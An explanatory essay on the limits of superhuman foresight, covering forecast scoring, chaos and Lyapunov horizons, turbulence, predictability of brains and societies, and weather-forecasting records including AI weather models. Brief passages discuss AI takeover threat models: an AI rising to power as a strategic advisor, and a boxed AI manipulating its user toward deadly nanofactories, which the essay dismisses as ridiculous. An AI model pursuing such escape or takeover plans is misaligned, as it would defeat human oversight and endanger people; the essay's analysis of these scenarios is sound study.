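# Limits on superhuman foresight: chaos, self-altering predictions and opponents who respond

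## What foresight is and when it is worth anything

An AI advisor, which writers on AI safety often call an oracle, answers questions and recommends actions but does not act itself. Suppose a person, firm or state consults an advisor that reasons far better than any human, and people then carry out its advice. A drug company might ask which of two compounds to take into trials, and a foreign ministry might ask how a neighbour would react to sanctions. The advice can only be as good as the advisor's predictions of what would follow, and several features of the world might limit those predictions however well the advisor reasons.

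Chaos limits foresight in systems such as the atmosphere or a pinball table, where small errors in measuring the present grow until they make the forecast useless. Social life may be unpredictable because the success of a song or the outbreak of a riot can depend on accidents too small and numerous for anyone to record. Some systems are reflexive, meaning that their behaviour changes in response to predictions about them. A forecast of a bank run, for example, can cause one. Opponents may also respond by choosing at random, changing their plans, or hiding and falsifying the facts the advisor relies on.

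Foresight is the ability to assign accurate probabilities to future events, including events that depend on one's own actions. An advisor could have as much foresight as physics permits and still answer "50%" to many questions.

Someone making a decision usually wants conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some other event or action occurs. The ministry wants the probability of a trade war if it imposes sanctions, and the probability if it does not. Conditional forecasts are harder to check than plain ones, since the ministry will take only one of the two courses and nobody will see where the other would have led. The advisor can also mistake a sign of a trade war for a cause of one. Past sanctions may have preceded trade wars mostly because governments impose sanctions when relations are already bad, and the advisor has to separate that pattern from whatever the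 sanctions themselves would cause.

The horizon is how far ahead forecasts still beat a simple baseline, such as the historical frequency of the event. *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, a technical memorandum on the forecasts of the European weather centre ECMWF, defines it for weather as the lead time at which forecasts stop beating the climatological distribution, the historical spread of the weather. The horizon depends on the kind of question. Astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead, but nobody can forecast tonight's lottery draw. The edge is the difference in accuracy or expected payoff between the advisor's user and a rival who has no advisor, so even a long horizon gives no edge if the rival can forecast just as far ahead.

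### Epistemic and irreducible uncertainty

A player who has not looked at a shuffled deck gives the ace of spades one chance in 52 of being on top. The cards already have a definite order, so lifting the top card would settle the question. Uncertainty like this, which more data or better reasoning could remove, is called epistemic. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of decaying within the hour, and according to standard quantum mechanics, no inspection of the atom would allow a better prediction. Uncertainty that remains even for a reasoner with all the physically obtainable information is called irreducible, or aleatory.

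Most practical questions fall somewhere between the deck and the atom, depending on what someone can measure. Just before the dealer shuffles that same deck, a person across the table can say nothing useful about the order that will result. A high-speed camera might follow many of the cards through a single shuffle. Predicting the order before the dealer picks up the deck would take measurements of muscles and nerves that no existing instrument can make, and perhaps none ever could.

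*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) traces such small uncertainties to the finite precision of instruments, numerical error in calculation, outside forces that a model leaves out, thermal noise and quantum effects. Better equipment shrinks some of these, but nothing eliminates the rest. Commenters on the copy posted to the discussion site LessWrong disagreed about how much this proves. One suggested that chaos describes an observer's relation to a phenomenon, so a machine with better data might predict a system that present-day humans cannot. Another replied that even in a deterministic universe, a reasoner without perfect knowledge of a chaotic system's starting state will see its predictions drift away from what happens. These points are compatible, because better instruments can move the limit on prediction without removing it.

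An advisor that only answers questions relies on its users for most of the data it reasons from. It can tell them what would be worth measuring, but they have to build the instrument, place the sensor or recruit the informant. Until they do, the uncertainty remains, even if it is epistemic in principle.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page article from the US Weather Bureau. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, the Brier score is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

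BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0 for perfect forecasting to 1 for a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time. Three invented forecasts show the arithmetic.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 70% | It rains (1) | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
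| Minister resigns this month | 20% | Minister stays (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Merger closes by June | 90% | Merger collapses (0) | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.94, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.31. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so one confident mistake made the forecaster do worse than that, even though the other two forecasts were sensible. If the forecaster had given the merger a 60% chance, the score would have been 0.16.

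The squaring also rewards honesty. Suppose that the event has probability p and the forecaster states q. The expected squared gap is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero when q equals p, so a forecaster who believes the probability is p does best by reporting p. The second term does not depend on the forecaster. If p is the probability that the best obtainable information supports, no advisor could remove p(1 − p) from the score. This term is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a probability of 90%.

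Brier's original version adds up the gaps for every possible outcome, so a rain forecast counts once for "rain" and once for "no rain", and the scale runs from 0 to 2. In his example, ten actual rain forecasts score 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% each time would have scored 0.42. Both scores would be half as large on the modern scale.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warns in its training material against comparing Brier scores from different samples. It uses a skill score instead, which measures the proportional improvement over a standard forecast such as the historical average. For Brier's ten forecasts, the improvement is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 55%. The horizon is the point at which the skill score falls to zero.

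Calibration, a narrower property than accuracy, is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, they happen 70% of the time. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained after only half of those that put the chance at 80% or more, so the forecaster was badly overconfident when predicting that rain was likely. But in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells residents nothing they didn't already know. Brier noted that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1, provided the outcomes bear them out.

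### When a forecast can change a choice

A forecast can be accurate without being useful. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happened, from its value, which is the benefit decision makers get from using it. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote him as saying that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value." Any value they have comes through the decisions they influence.

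Suppose a user stakes 1 at even money on whether an event will happen, and may take either side. If the user knows only that the chance is 50%, the expected gain is zero. Now suppose the user also has a calibrated forecaster, who says 60% half the time and 40% the other half. By betting on the event when the forecast is 60% and against it when the forecast is 40%, the user wins 60% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per bet. This is also the user's expected edge over a rival who has to bet on the same events without the forecasts.

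Forecasts can be more accurate than what the user already knew and still be worth nothing. With one change to the example, the user already knows that the chance is 80%, and the forecaster refines this to 85% on half of the occasions and 75% on the other half. Without the forecaster, the user backs the event every time and expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With the forecaster, the user still backs it every time, and expects 0.7 on the better occasions and 0.5 on the worse ones, which again averages 0.6.

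This is because both forecasts are above the break-even point, which for an even-money bet is 50%, and not because the refinement was small. If the forecaster says 95% or 65% instead, the expected Brier score improves by 0.0225, more than twice the 0.01 by which the 60-or-40 forecaster improved on a flat 50%. The value is still zero, because the user would back the event at both 95% and 65%. Forecasts on both sides of the break-even point would have value, and that point depends on the terms of the bet. Suppose the user can buy or sell, at a price of 0.80, a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. The break-even point is now 80%, and the forecaster who says 85% or 75% is worth 0.05 per contract, because the user buys at 85% and sells at 75%.

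In *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, the operations researcher Alan Washburn applies the same reasoning to war. He imagines a commander deciding whether to fire at a tank that has a 90% chance of being hostile and a 10% chance of being friendly. The tank's serial number is equally likely to be odd or even. Learning whether the number is odd or even removes 1 bit of uncertainty (the bit is the standard unit of information), while learning whose tank it is removes only 0.469 bits on average. Yet only whose tank it is bears on whether to shoot. An advisor could likewise answer a thousand questions correctly and leave its user no better off, if none of the answers bore on the user's decisions.

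Washburn also reports a case where the forecast did affect the choice. Griggs, Parnell and Lehmkuhl (1997) modelled the planning of air strikes in good, marginal or bad weather, and valued each plan by the targets destroyed minus the aircraft lost. The best plan without a weather forecast was worth 119.4. Choosing the plan after seeing an imperfect forecast raised the value to 139.7, about 17% more, with the same aircraft and weapons.

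Washburn argues that information is valuable only to a decision maker who is uncertain and can act on it. The second condition is easy to forget when the advisor is very intelligent. He cites an American general's worry that soldiers who had more information but couldn't use it would "just die smarter". Similarly, a small state that knows exactly when a large neighbour will invade may have few good options.

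Free information never lowers the expected payoff of a single decision maker who interprets it correctly, since the decision maker can always ignore it. Washburn points out that this rules out disinformation, and he suspects that disinformation only makes sense where there is a competitor.

### Three claims about limits

People often conflate three claims about superhuman foresight that need separate evidence: that predictability has a limit, that humans are already near it, and that the limit would prevent anyone from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

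Hardly anyone disputes that foresight has some limit, since no one can predict when a single atom will decay. Whether humans are near that limit is a separate question. Suppose the best possible Brier score on some set of questions is 0.10. An advisor can add almost nothing if the best human forecasters already score 0.11, but can halve their score if it is 0.20. Heninger and Johnson observe that there can be little room above human performance either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. A LessWrong commenter complained that their essay nevertheless conflated "not omniscient" with "not far above humans", which seems fair.

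Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* takes it as uncontroversial that forecasting has a maximum somewhere above current performance, and argues about how far above. The forecasting researcher Daniel Reeves found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only a few per cent on sports results and film receipts, which could mean that little predictable signal remains. The post still puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI systems, which have already come close to the top human forecasters, will go far beyond them.

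A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals combined. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, whether a lead is decisive depends on the circumstances, and a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

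People who expect such an advantage from AI mostly do not derive it from foresight. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first actor to build a superintelligent system would use it to speed up AI research, and so keep extending its lead, and to develop weapons that could cheaply neutralize everyone else's defences. Neither step needs an accurate forecast of the distant future, so dominance by this route could be possible even if the future is largely unpredictable and humans are already close to the limit of foresight. Dominance could also be unachievable even if humans are far from that limit. The same paper describes a rival "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without enabling any one actor to prevail over all the others.

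History does not settle the question. Commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post on Bostrom's book, argued over the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. One took them as proof that a few hundred men with better technology could defeat millions. Others answered that epidemics and local allies were major causes of the Spanish victories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, thought the allies made the conquests a closer parallel to AI, because an AI might also rise by acting as a "strategic advisor" to one side in a human war. He had in mind an AI that ends up in charge itself, but an obedient advisor could help its user in the same way. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that ordinary growth would give a team a decisive advantage, because even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would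 leave one with a billion-dollar budget producing a modest fraction of world output. He thought such an advantage plausible mainly if capabilities jumped quickly and took most of the world by surprise.

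## Chaos: why better measurement buys little extra time

A system shows sensitive dependence on initial conditions if two almost identical starting states soon develop in quite different ways. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this in a model of convection that he published in 1963. The model has only three equations and no random term, yet tiny changes in the starting numbers led to drastically different results. According to *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026), a set of lecture notes, the central lesson is that determinism and predictability are different things. Lorenz's own example of a tiny change was a sea gull. Philip Merilees, who convened the session where Lorenz was to speak, put the now famous butterfly in the talk's title while Lorenz was out of the country.

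### The horizon formula

In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If the error in measuring the starting state is δ₀, the error after a time t is about

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate of growth. Its formal definition takes the limit of a vanishingly small initial error, followed a very long way:

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ₀→0) (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀)

A positive λ is the usual sign of chaos. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, which is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

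Suppose a forecast stops being useful once its error reaches Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If a new instrument is k times as precise, δ₀ becomes δ₀/k and the horizon becomes T + (ln k)/λ, so multiplying the precision by k only adds a fixed amount of time. In a system where errors double every day, measuring the starting state to within a thousandth of the tolerable error allows a forecast about 10 days ahead. Measuring it to within a millionth extends this to about 20 days, and to within a billionth, about 30. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns.

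The exponent λ is a property of the system and Δ depends on what the user needs, so a more intelligent forecaster can only reduce δ₀, by designing better instruments or extracting more from their readings. The formula also assumes a perfect model of the system. Such a forecaster could therefore recover the time human forecasters lose through errors in their equations, but any further gain would grow only with the logarithm of the reduction in δ₀.

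*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the formula strictly holds only while both errors are very small. Once an error is about as large as the system's whole range of behaviour, it can't grow any further.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) calculated the horizon for an idealised pinball table. Three disks of radius R stand in an equilateral triangle, at least a distance L apart. The ball moves without friction and rebounds perfectly, and the player wants to keep it between the disks for as long as possible.

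Suppose the ball is heading for a point slightly to one side of a disk's centre, so that its line of travel misses the centre by a distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path, offset by a tiny distance db₀, strikes at an angle that differs by dθ, where db₀ = R cos θ dθ. A bounce turns a ball through 2θ, so the two balls leave in directions that differ by 2dθ. By the time they have travelled a distance L to the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Substituting for dθ gives

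db₁ ≥ (2L / (R cos θ)) db₀ ≥ (2L/R) db₀

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce, so after N bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5^N. In the horizon formula, λ is then ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. Glancing hits increase the error more. If the ball strikes 60 degrees away from head-on, cos θ is one half and the error grows tenfold.

The forecast fails when the error reaches about 2 cm, the radius of a disk, because one ball could then hit the centre of a disk that the other misses.

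| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the forecast fails |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres (a good camera) | about 3 |
| 0.1 micrometres (1,000 times better) | about 8 |
| 0.1 nanometres, the width of an atom (1,000,000 times better) | about 12 |

Heninger grants that a superintelligence might predict eight bounces better than humans if it could design sharper cameras or machine the table more precisely. But with the same 0.1 mm camera, it would lose track of the ball at around the fourth bounce, as would a competent physics student.

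Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from extending the table indefinitely. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets a minimum on the product of the uncertainties in an object's position and momentum. Measuring the ball's position more precisely therefore makes its velocity less certain, and the velocity error also grows from bounce to bounce. Heninger puts the limit on precision at the width of an atom. That is a plausible practical limit, since the ball and the disks consist of atoms in constant thermal motion, but the strict quantum limit is lower for something so heavy. For an 80-gram ball that takes a twentieth of a second to cross between disks, the best compromise between the two uncertainties is an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. The "12" is therefore too low as a limit in principle, but measuring ten million times more precisely than the width of an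 atom adds only ten bounces, and no further gain is possible.

A full quantum calculation doesn't avoid the limit either. It represents the ball by a wave function, which gives the probability of finding the ball in each place. Heninger explains that this wave function spreads as fast as the classical error does. Once it covers the table, the uncertainty about where the ball will be found can't be reduced.

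### Flows with many scales

Under the horizon formula, ever more precise measurement can extend a forecast without limit. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that this is not true of some fluids. Two states of such a fluid that differ by a small observational error would become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and reducing the initial error would not lengthen that time.

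Better measurement adds little forecast time because a turbulent fluid contains eddies of many sizes, and the small ones turn over faster. In the standard theory of turbulence, turnover time is proportional to the eddy's length to the power 2/3, so an eddy one-eighth as long turns over in a quarter of the time. Palmer, in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, assumes that an error in eddies of one size spoils the forecast for eddies twice as large in about one turnover time of the larger eddy, so uncertainty about a butterfly's wings becomes uncertainty about a gust and later about a cyclone.

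Let T₀ be the turnover time of the largest eddies. Each time observers halve the smallest scale they can resolve, the error has one more step to climb, but the new step takes only 2^(−2/3), or 63%, as long as the one before. Even with infinitely many steps, the total is finite:

T = T₀ (1 + 2^(−2/3) + 2^(−4/3) + …) = T₀ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 T₀

The next table compares this with ordinary chaos in which errors double every T₀. Each halving applies to the initial error in the ordinary case and to the smallest resolved scale in the turbulent case.

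| Number of halvings | Horizon in ordinary chaos | Horizon in a flow with many scales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 T₀ | 1.00 T₀ |
| 2 | 2 T₀ | 1.63 T₀ |
| 5 | 5 T₀ | 2.43 T₀ |
| 10 | 10 T₀ | 2.68 T₀ |
| 20 | 20 T₀ | 2.70 T₀ |

Ten halvings would take observers from eddies 1,000 km across to eddies about 1 km across. Measuring all the smaller eddies as well would add less than 0.03 T₀ to the forecast. The figure of 2.7 rests on the rough assumption that each step takes exactly one turnover, so it is better read as "a few turnover times". In ordinary chaos a small error grows at the same proportional rate however small it is, but Valadão and colleagues estimate that in turbulence, halving the error in the fluid's speed quadruples that rate.

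In a real fluid the steps do not go on forever, because viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies. Below that size, errors grow exponentially in the ordinary way, and more precise measurement could in principle extend the forecast again. Valadão and colleagues give a formula for how much more precision this would take. For air moving at 10 metres a second with eddies a kilometre across, the Lyapunov exponent is around 30,000 per turnover time. Extending the horizon by one turnover time would mean shrinking the error by a factor of 1 followed by more than 13,000 zeros. Long before that, the error would be smaller than the random thermal motion of the air's molecules, which nobody can control.

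The same researchers tested the effect of thermal motion in a simplified model of turbulence, which tracks the fluid's speed at each scale but has no spatial layout. They started two copies from identical states and gave them different thermal noise. The copies diverged, and once the differences were large enough, they grew just as they would have without noise. The researchers estimated that the effects of thermal noise reach the largest eddies in about one turnover time. They also introduced a disturbance smaller than the smallest eddies to represent a butterfly. Viscosity at first shrank the disturbance, in some cases until it was indistinguishable from thermal noise. Both a butterfly and the thermal motion of the air around it could therefore, in principle, alter the weather.

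Lorenz's result is less well established than the pinball calculation. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that his model used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a pattern of energy associated with ordinary turbulence. Snyder (2004), in *On the predictability of flows with many scales*, reported that turbulence models suggest an intrinsic limit to predictability in three dimensions but not in two. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues also questioned the limit, using known mathematical results on two-dimensional flow. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) presents calculations in which interactions among many eddies make the large-scale motion more predictable. Palmer notes that nobody has proved or disproved that the full equations for a viscous fluid in three dimensions have a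 finite prediction horizon, a problem he links to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes.

Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory guarantees that predictability in the atmosphere eventually decays but doesn't establish how quickly, so researchers have to estimate the number of days with weather models. In simulations of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the errors were largest at the longest wavelengths from the start. Forecasts may therefore often fail because of errors in large features, well before errors at the smallest scales have spread to large ones.

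### From chaos to a low ceiling

Heninger and Johnson used chaos to argue that on some tasks even a superintelligence could not do much better than people. They had in mind a famous passage from 1814, in which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

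1. Every measurement leaves some uncertainty about a system's present state, and part of that uncertainty is irreducible.
2. In a chaotic system the uncertainty grows until no reasoner can predict what in particular the system will do.
3. Many systems that people care about are chaotic, perhaps including human brains.
4. Performing well at many tasks requires predicting what will follow from each available choice.
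5. Such tasks therefore have a low ceiling, and a superintelligence's advantage over humans in them is small.

The pinball calculation supports the claim that irreducible uncertainty grows, at least for particular events, but averages can still be predictable. Nobody can say where the ball will be after 30 bounces, but someone who has watched ten thousand games can say how often it is still between the disks. Valadão and colleagues describe a similar pattern in turbulence, where different thermal noise leads to different flows but the possible flows follow a well-defined distribution. Palmer quotes the physicist Roger Penrose's remark that a computed forecast may not match the weather that arrives, but is still plausible as weather. An insurer setting premiums for storm damage needs the distribution of storms and doesn't need to know when a particular one will arrive.

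Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could predict such statistics better than people do, but they describe two kinds of system in which even the statistics become unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos the distribution shifts erratically over time, and in multistable chaos the system can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it started. Where neither applies, the best forecast beyond the horizon is the long-run frequency. A rival with a good historical record already knows that frequency, so the advisor has an edge only where the record is short or misleading.

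Chaos can also be too slow to matter. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but their errors take millions of years to grow, so astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives the example of the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle. It puts the mantle's Lyapunov time, if the motion is chaotic at all, at probably no less than 100,000 years, so an error would grow by only 0.1% in a century. Earthquakes are still hard to predict, because conditions inside a fault are hard to measure and because rock breaks far faster than the mantle moves. Better sensors and better physics might help with the measurement problem. Forecasters therefore need to estimate a chaotic system's Lyapunov exponent before they can judge how far ahead it can be predicted.

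### Chaos in brains and societies

Advice about rivals, voters or customers depends on predicting people, so it matters whether brains are chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), also mainly by Heninger and Johnson, collects evidence at each scale from molecules to societies.

Single neurons can behave chaotically in conditions close to those in a living animal. In one network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the network's state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Experiments show that salamander and human retinas can move in and out of chaos as the rate of a flashing light changes. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above 9, the response repeats only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, it becomes chaotic, and people report that the light is flickering.

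Evidence about the whole brain is weaker. Electrical scalp recordings during an epileptic seizure are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. Other parts of the nervous system are very regular. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) describes the 40,000 neurons that control the heart, which are so precise that a transplanted heart can beat for a decade or more without outside control.

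Atomic noise would make behaviour irreducibly uncertain only if it passed through every scale up to the whole brain. Any non-chaotic level in between would average it away, as in a computer, where engineers design each bit to stay at 0 or 1 whatever its atoms are doing. AI Impacts finds examples of amplification elsewhere in biology, such as a magnetic sense in birds that seems to depend on the quantum spins of electrons, but knows of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain. A single photon can trigger a light-sensitive cell in the eye, but the retina does not seem to signal the brain until it has detected close to ten. AI Impacts still thinks it likely that an unbroken chain of amplification exists in some important part of the brain, some of the time, though it acknowledges that the answer was less clear than it had hoped.

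Even if the chain exists, people are not necessarily unpredictable beyond a second or so. Anyone can forecast whether a colleague will turn up to work tomorrow and usually be right. That would be hopeless if uncertainty doubled every 0.4 seconds without limit, because it would double 216,000 times in a day. The rapid growth concerns the detailed firing of neurons, and it probably rules out predicting a person by running a copy of their brain ahead of the original. But habits, interests and appointments constrain what a person does however the individual neurons fire. AI Impacts calls the strong claim that people are wholly unpredictable "clearly false", and suggests that people predict one another with rules of thumb that a superintelligence might improve on.

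AI Impacts is more tentative about societies, where it claims little expertise. Traffic flow can be chaotic, and some studies have reported chaos in financial markets. AI Impacts is sceptical of the market studies because traders would exploit any pattern they found, and the pattern would then disappear. It leaves historians to decide whether one person can have a lasting effect on history, which amounts to asking whether societies are sensitive to their initial conditions.

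### Does the argument prove too much?

The weakest step in Heninger's argument is the inference from limits on prediction to limits on skill. One commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the LessWrong copy of his piece, asked whether a result of 13 bounces, or 1,200, would have shown that skill at pinball has no limit. The commenter argued that if the conclusion would be the same whatever the number, the calculation cannot support it. A later reviewer accepted the mathematics but not the inference, and cited a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Heninger had already conceded much of this by explaining that experts catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps where its motion is predictable.

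A broader objection is that if chaos kept a superintelligence from achieving much, it should do the same to humans, who also live among chaotic systems they cannot predict and need predictions to plan. Yet, as a commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out, human brains have enabled people to travel to the moon and survive in Antarctica. People did this by finding regularities in the world and relying on them.

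Heninger and Johnson could answer that humans have already found most of the useful regularities and that what remains is chaos. This would save the conclusion, but chaos theory cannot show how much is left to discover. Continuing progress in science and engineering counts against the claim. So does the pair's own view, since AI Impacts observes that humans are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable. Its example of a task with plenty of room above human ability is chess, at which the best machine has beaten the best human since 1997.

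AI Impacts responds similarly to a related argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who think that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. On this view, a company run by a superintelligent AI might have no advantage over one whose human chief executive consults AI advisors. AI Impacts replies that chaos may reduce the gains from extra intelligence, but not necessarily to near zero, because finding and applying good rules of thumb is still difficult. It also points out that the data would look the same if chief executives needed charisma as well as intelligence and had to trade one against the other.

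The objection therefore refutes the claim that superhuman skill has a low general ceiling, but it does not remove the limits on particular forecasts, because humans cannot predict the thirtieth bounce either. Those limits rule out some plans, including one that AI Impacts calls ridiculous. In that plan, an AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes its user's tone of voice in the next conversation, which sets off a long sequence of events that ends with the AI possessing deadly nanofactories. The AI would have to foresee exactly how each person along the way would react, with no chance to correct a mistake.

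## Weather forecasting: how far the limit has moved

People have forecast the weather more often than any other chaotic system, and have scored those forecasts more carefully. Forecast centres can check every forecast within days, and their scores go back decades. The record therefore shows how far forecasts of a chaotic system have improved with better models, more data and, recently, machine learning.

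The usual test variable is the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 km up. Forecasters subtract the average for the place and season from both the forecast and the observed height, which leaves two maps of departures from normal, or anomalies. The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures how well the maps agree:

ACC = Σ w f o / √(Σ w f² × Σ w o²)

Here f is the forecast anomaly and o the observed anomaly at each point, both minus the map average, and w weights each point by the area it represents. A score of 1 means every high and low is in the right place, and 0 means the maps are unrelated. The score does not depend on the anomalies' overall strength, so a forecast with every anomaly half as large as it should be still scores 1. By convention, a forecast is useful until its ACC falls below 0.6. Forecasts that score somewhat lower can still beat the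 historical average, so the useful range is shorter than the horizon.

### A day per decade

*What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) puts the useful range of ECMWF's model, arguably the best in the world, at about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier, a gain of about a day per decade. Hurricane track forecasts improved at a similar rate. In 2016 the US National Hurricane Center's five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic had a smaller average error than its two-day forecasts in 1990. The gains came from faster computers, finer grids, more observations and better ways of combining observations with a model. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere improved most, because satellites filled the gaps between its few ground stations.

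The idea that this progress must stop at about two weeks predates most of the record. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Extrapolating from that rate produced the two-week limit. Lorenz's 1969 theory then gave a reason why better measurement might never extend it.

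### What a tenfold better start would add

Zhang and colleagues tested the two-week figure with ECMWF's operational model, which had a grid spacing of 9 km. They ran two kinds of ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states. In the first, the ten starting states differed by about as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the present weather. In the second, the differences were a tenth as large. They ran both for 20 days from six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. They measured error growth by comparing the forecasts with one another, not with the real weather. This treats the model as perfect, so any disagreement comes from the starting states.

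With today's uncertainty, the forecasts took 10 to 12 days to become as different from one another as randomly chosen weather for the season. With a tenth of the uncertainty, they took 14 to 15 days. One forecast with the reduced uncertainty, started on 24 December 2015, showed extreme cold over most of the United States and slightly mild weather in northern Europe on day 15. In reality, the cold came to northern Europe, and most of the United States was close to normal.

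Zhang and colleagues also estimated the value of smaller improvements.

| Cut in the error of the starting state | Extra forecast time |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 1 day |
| 50% | about 2 days |
| 90% | 3 to 5 days |

If every halving of the error added two days, as it would in ordinary chaos, a 90% cut would add between six and seven. The returns therefore fall off faster than the horizon formula predicts. To describe this, the researchers fitted an equation for the error ε, scaled so that 1 means no skill is left:

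dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

The α term is the ordinary exponential growth of errors in large weather systems. The β term stands for errors that spread up from small scales, such as thunderstorms, and it is there even when ε is zero. Solving the equation for the time a perfect start takes to reach an error ε₁ gives

T = (1/(α + β)) ln[(αε₁ + β) / (β(1 − ε₁))]

This time is infinite if β is zero, as in ordinary chaos, and finite for any positive β, as in Lorenz's 1969 theory. When the researchers put a starting error of one part in ten billion into their fitted equation, the curve was almost the same as for the tenfold cut. They concluded that any further improvement might extend forecasts by only hours or minutes.

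The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature. Even in the ensembles with the better start, errors swamped features smaller than 200 km in less than 3 days, those smaller than 400 km in less than 5, and those smaller than 1,000 km in less than 10. The two-week limit applies to large highs and lows, and forecasts of which town a thunderstorm will hit fail far sooner.

The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh objected that the experiment neglected errors in the model itself. Sun, Zhang and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) that a perfect model is the right assumption for finding the ultimate limit. They conceded that gaining the extra five days would require a nearly perfect model as well as a better starting state. They added that the estimate could change once global models have grids finer than about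 1 km and can represent storm clouds fully. A second model, from the United States, had shown similar error growth on a 3 km grid, but the team could run only one pair of ten-day simulations with it.

### What AI weather models have achieved

An AI weather model is a neural network that takes in the state of the atmosphere and outputs the state some hours later, usually 6 to 24. Feeding the output back in extends the forecast. Developers train most of these models on about 40 years of reanalysis, usually ECMWF's ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. Most AI weather models contain no equations of motion.

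Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the best operational system on 90% of 1,380 test measures in 2023 and took less than a minute to produce a ten-day forecast, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026). Newer models produce ensembles, which researchers score with the continuous ranked probability score. It extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature by adding up the Brier scores for every threshold the temperature might exceed. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models rival physics-based ones up to about two weeks ahead, and have recently begun to rival them on probabilistic scores at about a month. Skill at a month means somewhat better odds on, say, a warm spell, not knowledge of the weather on a given day.

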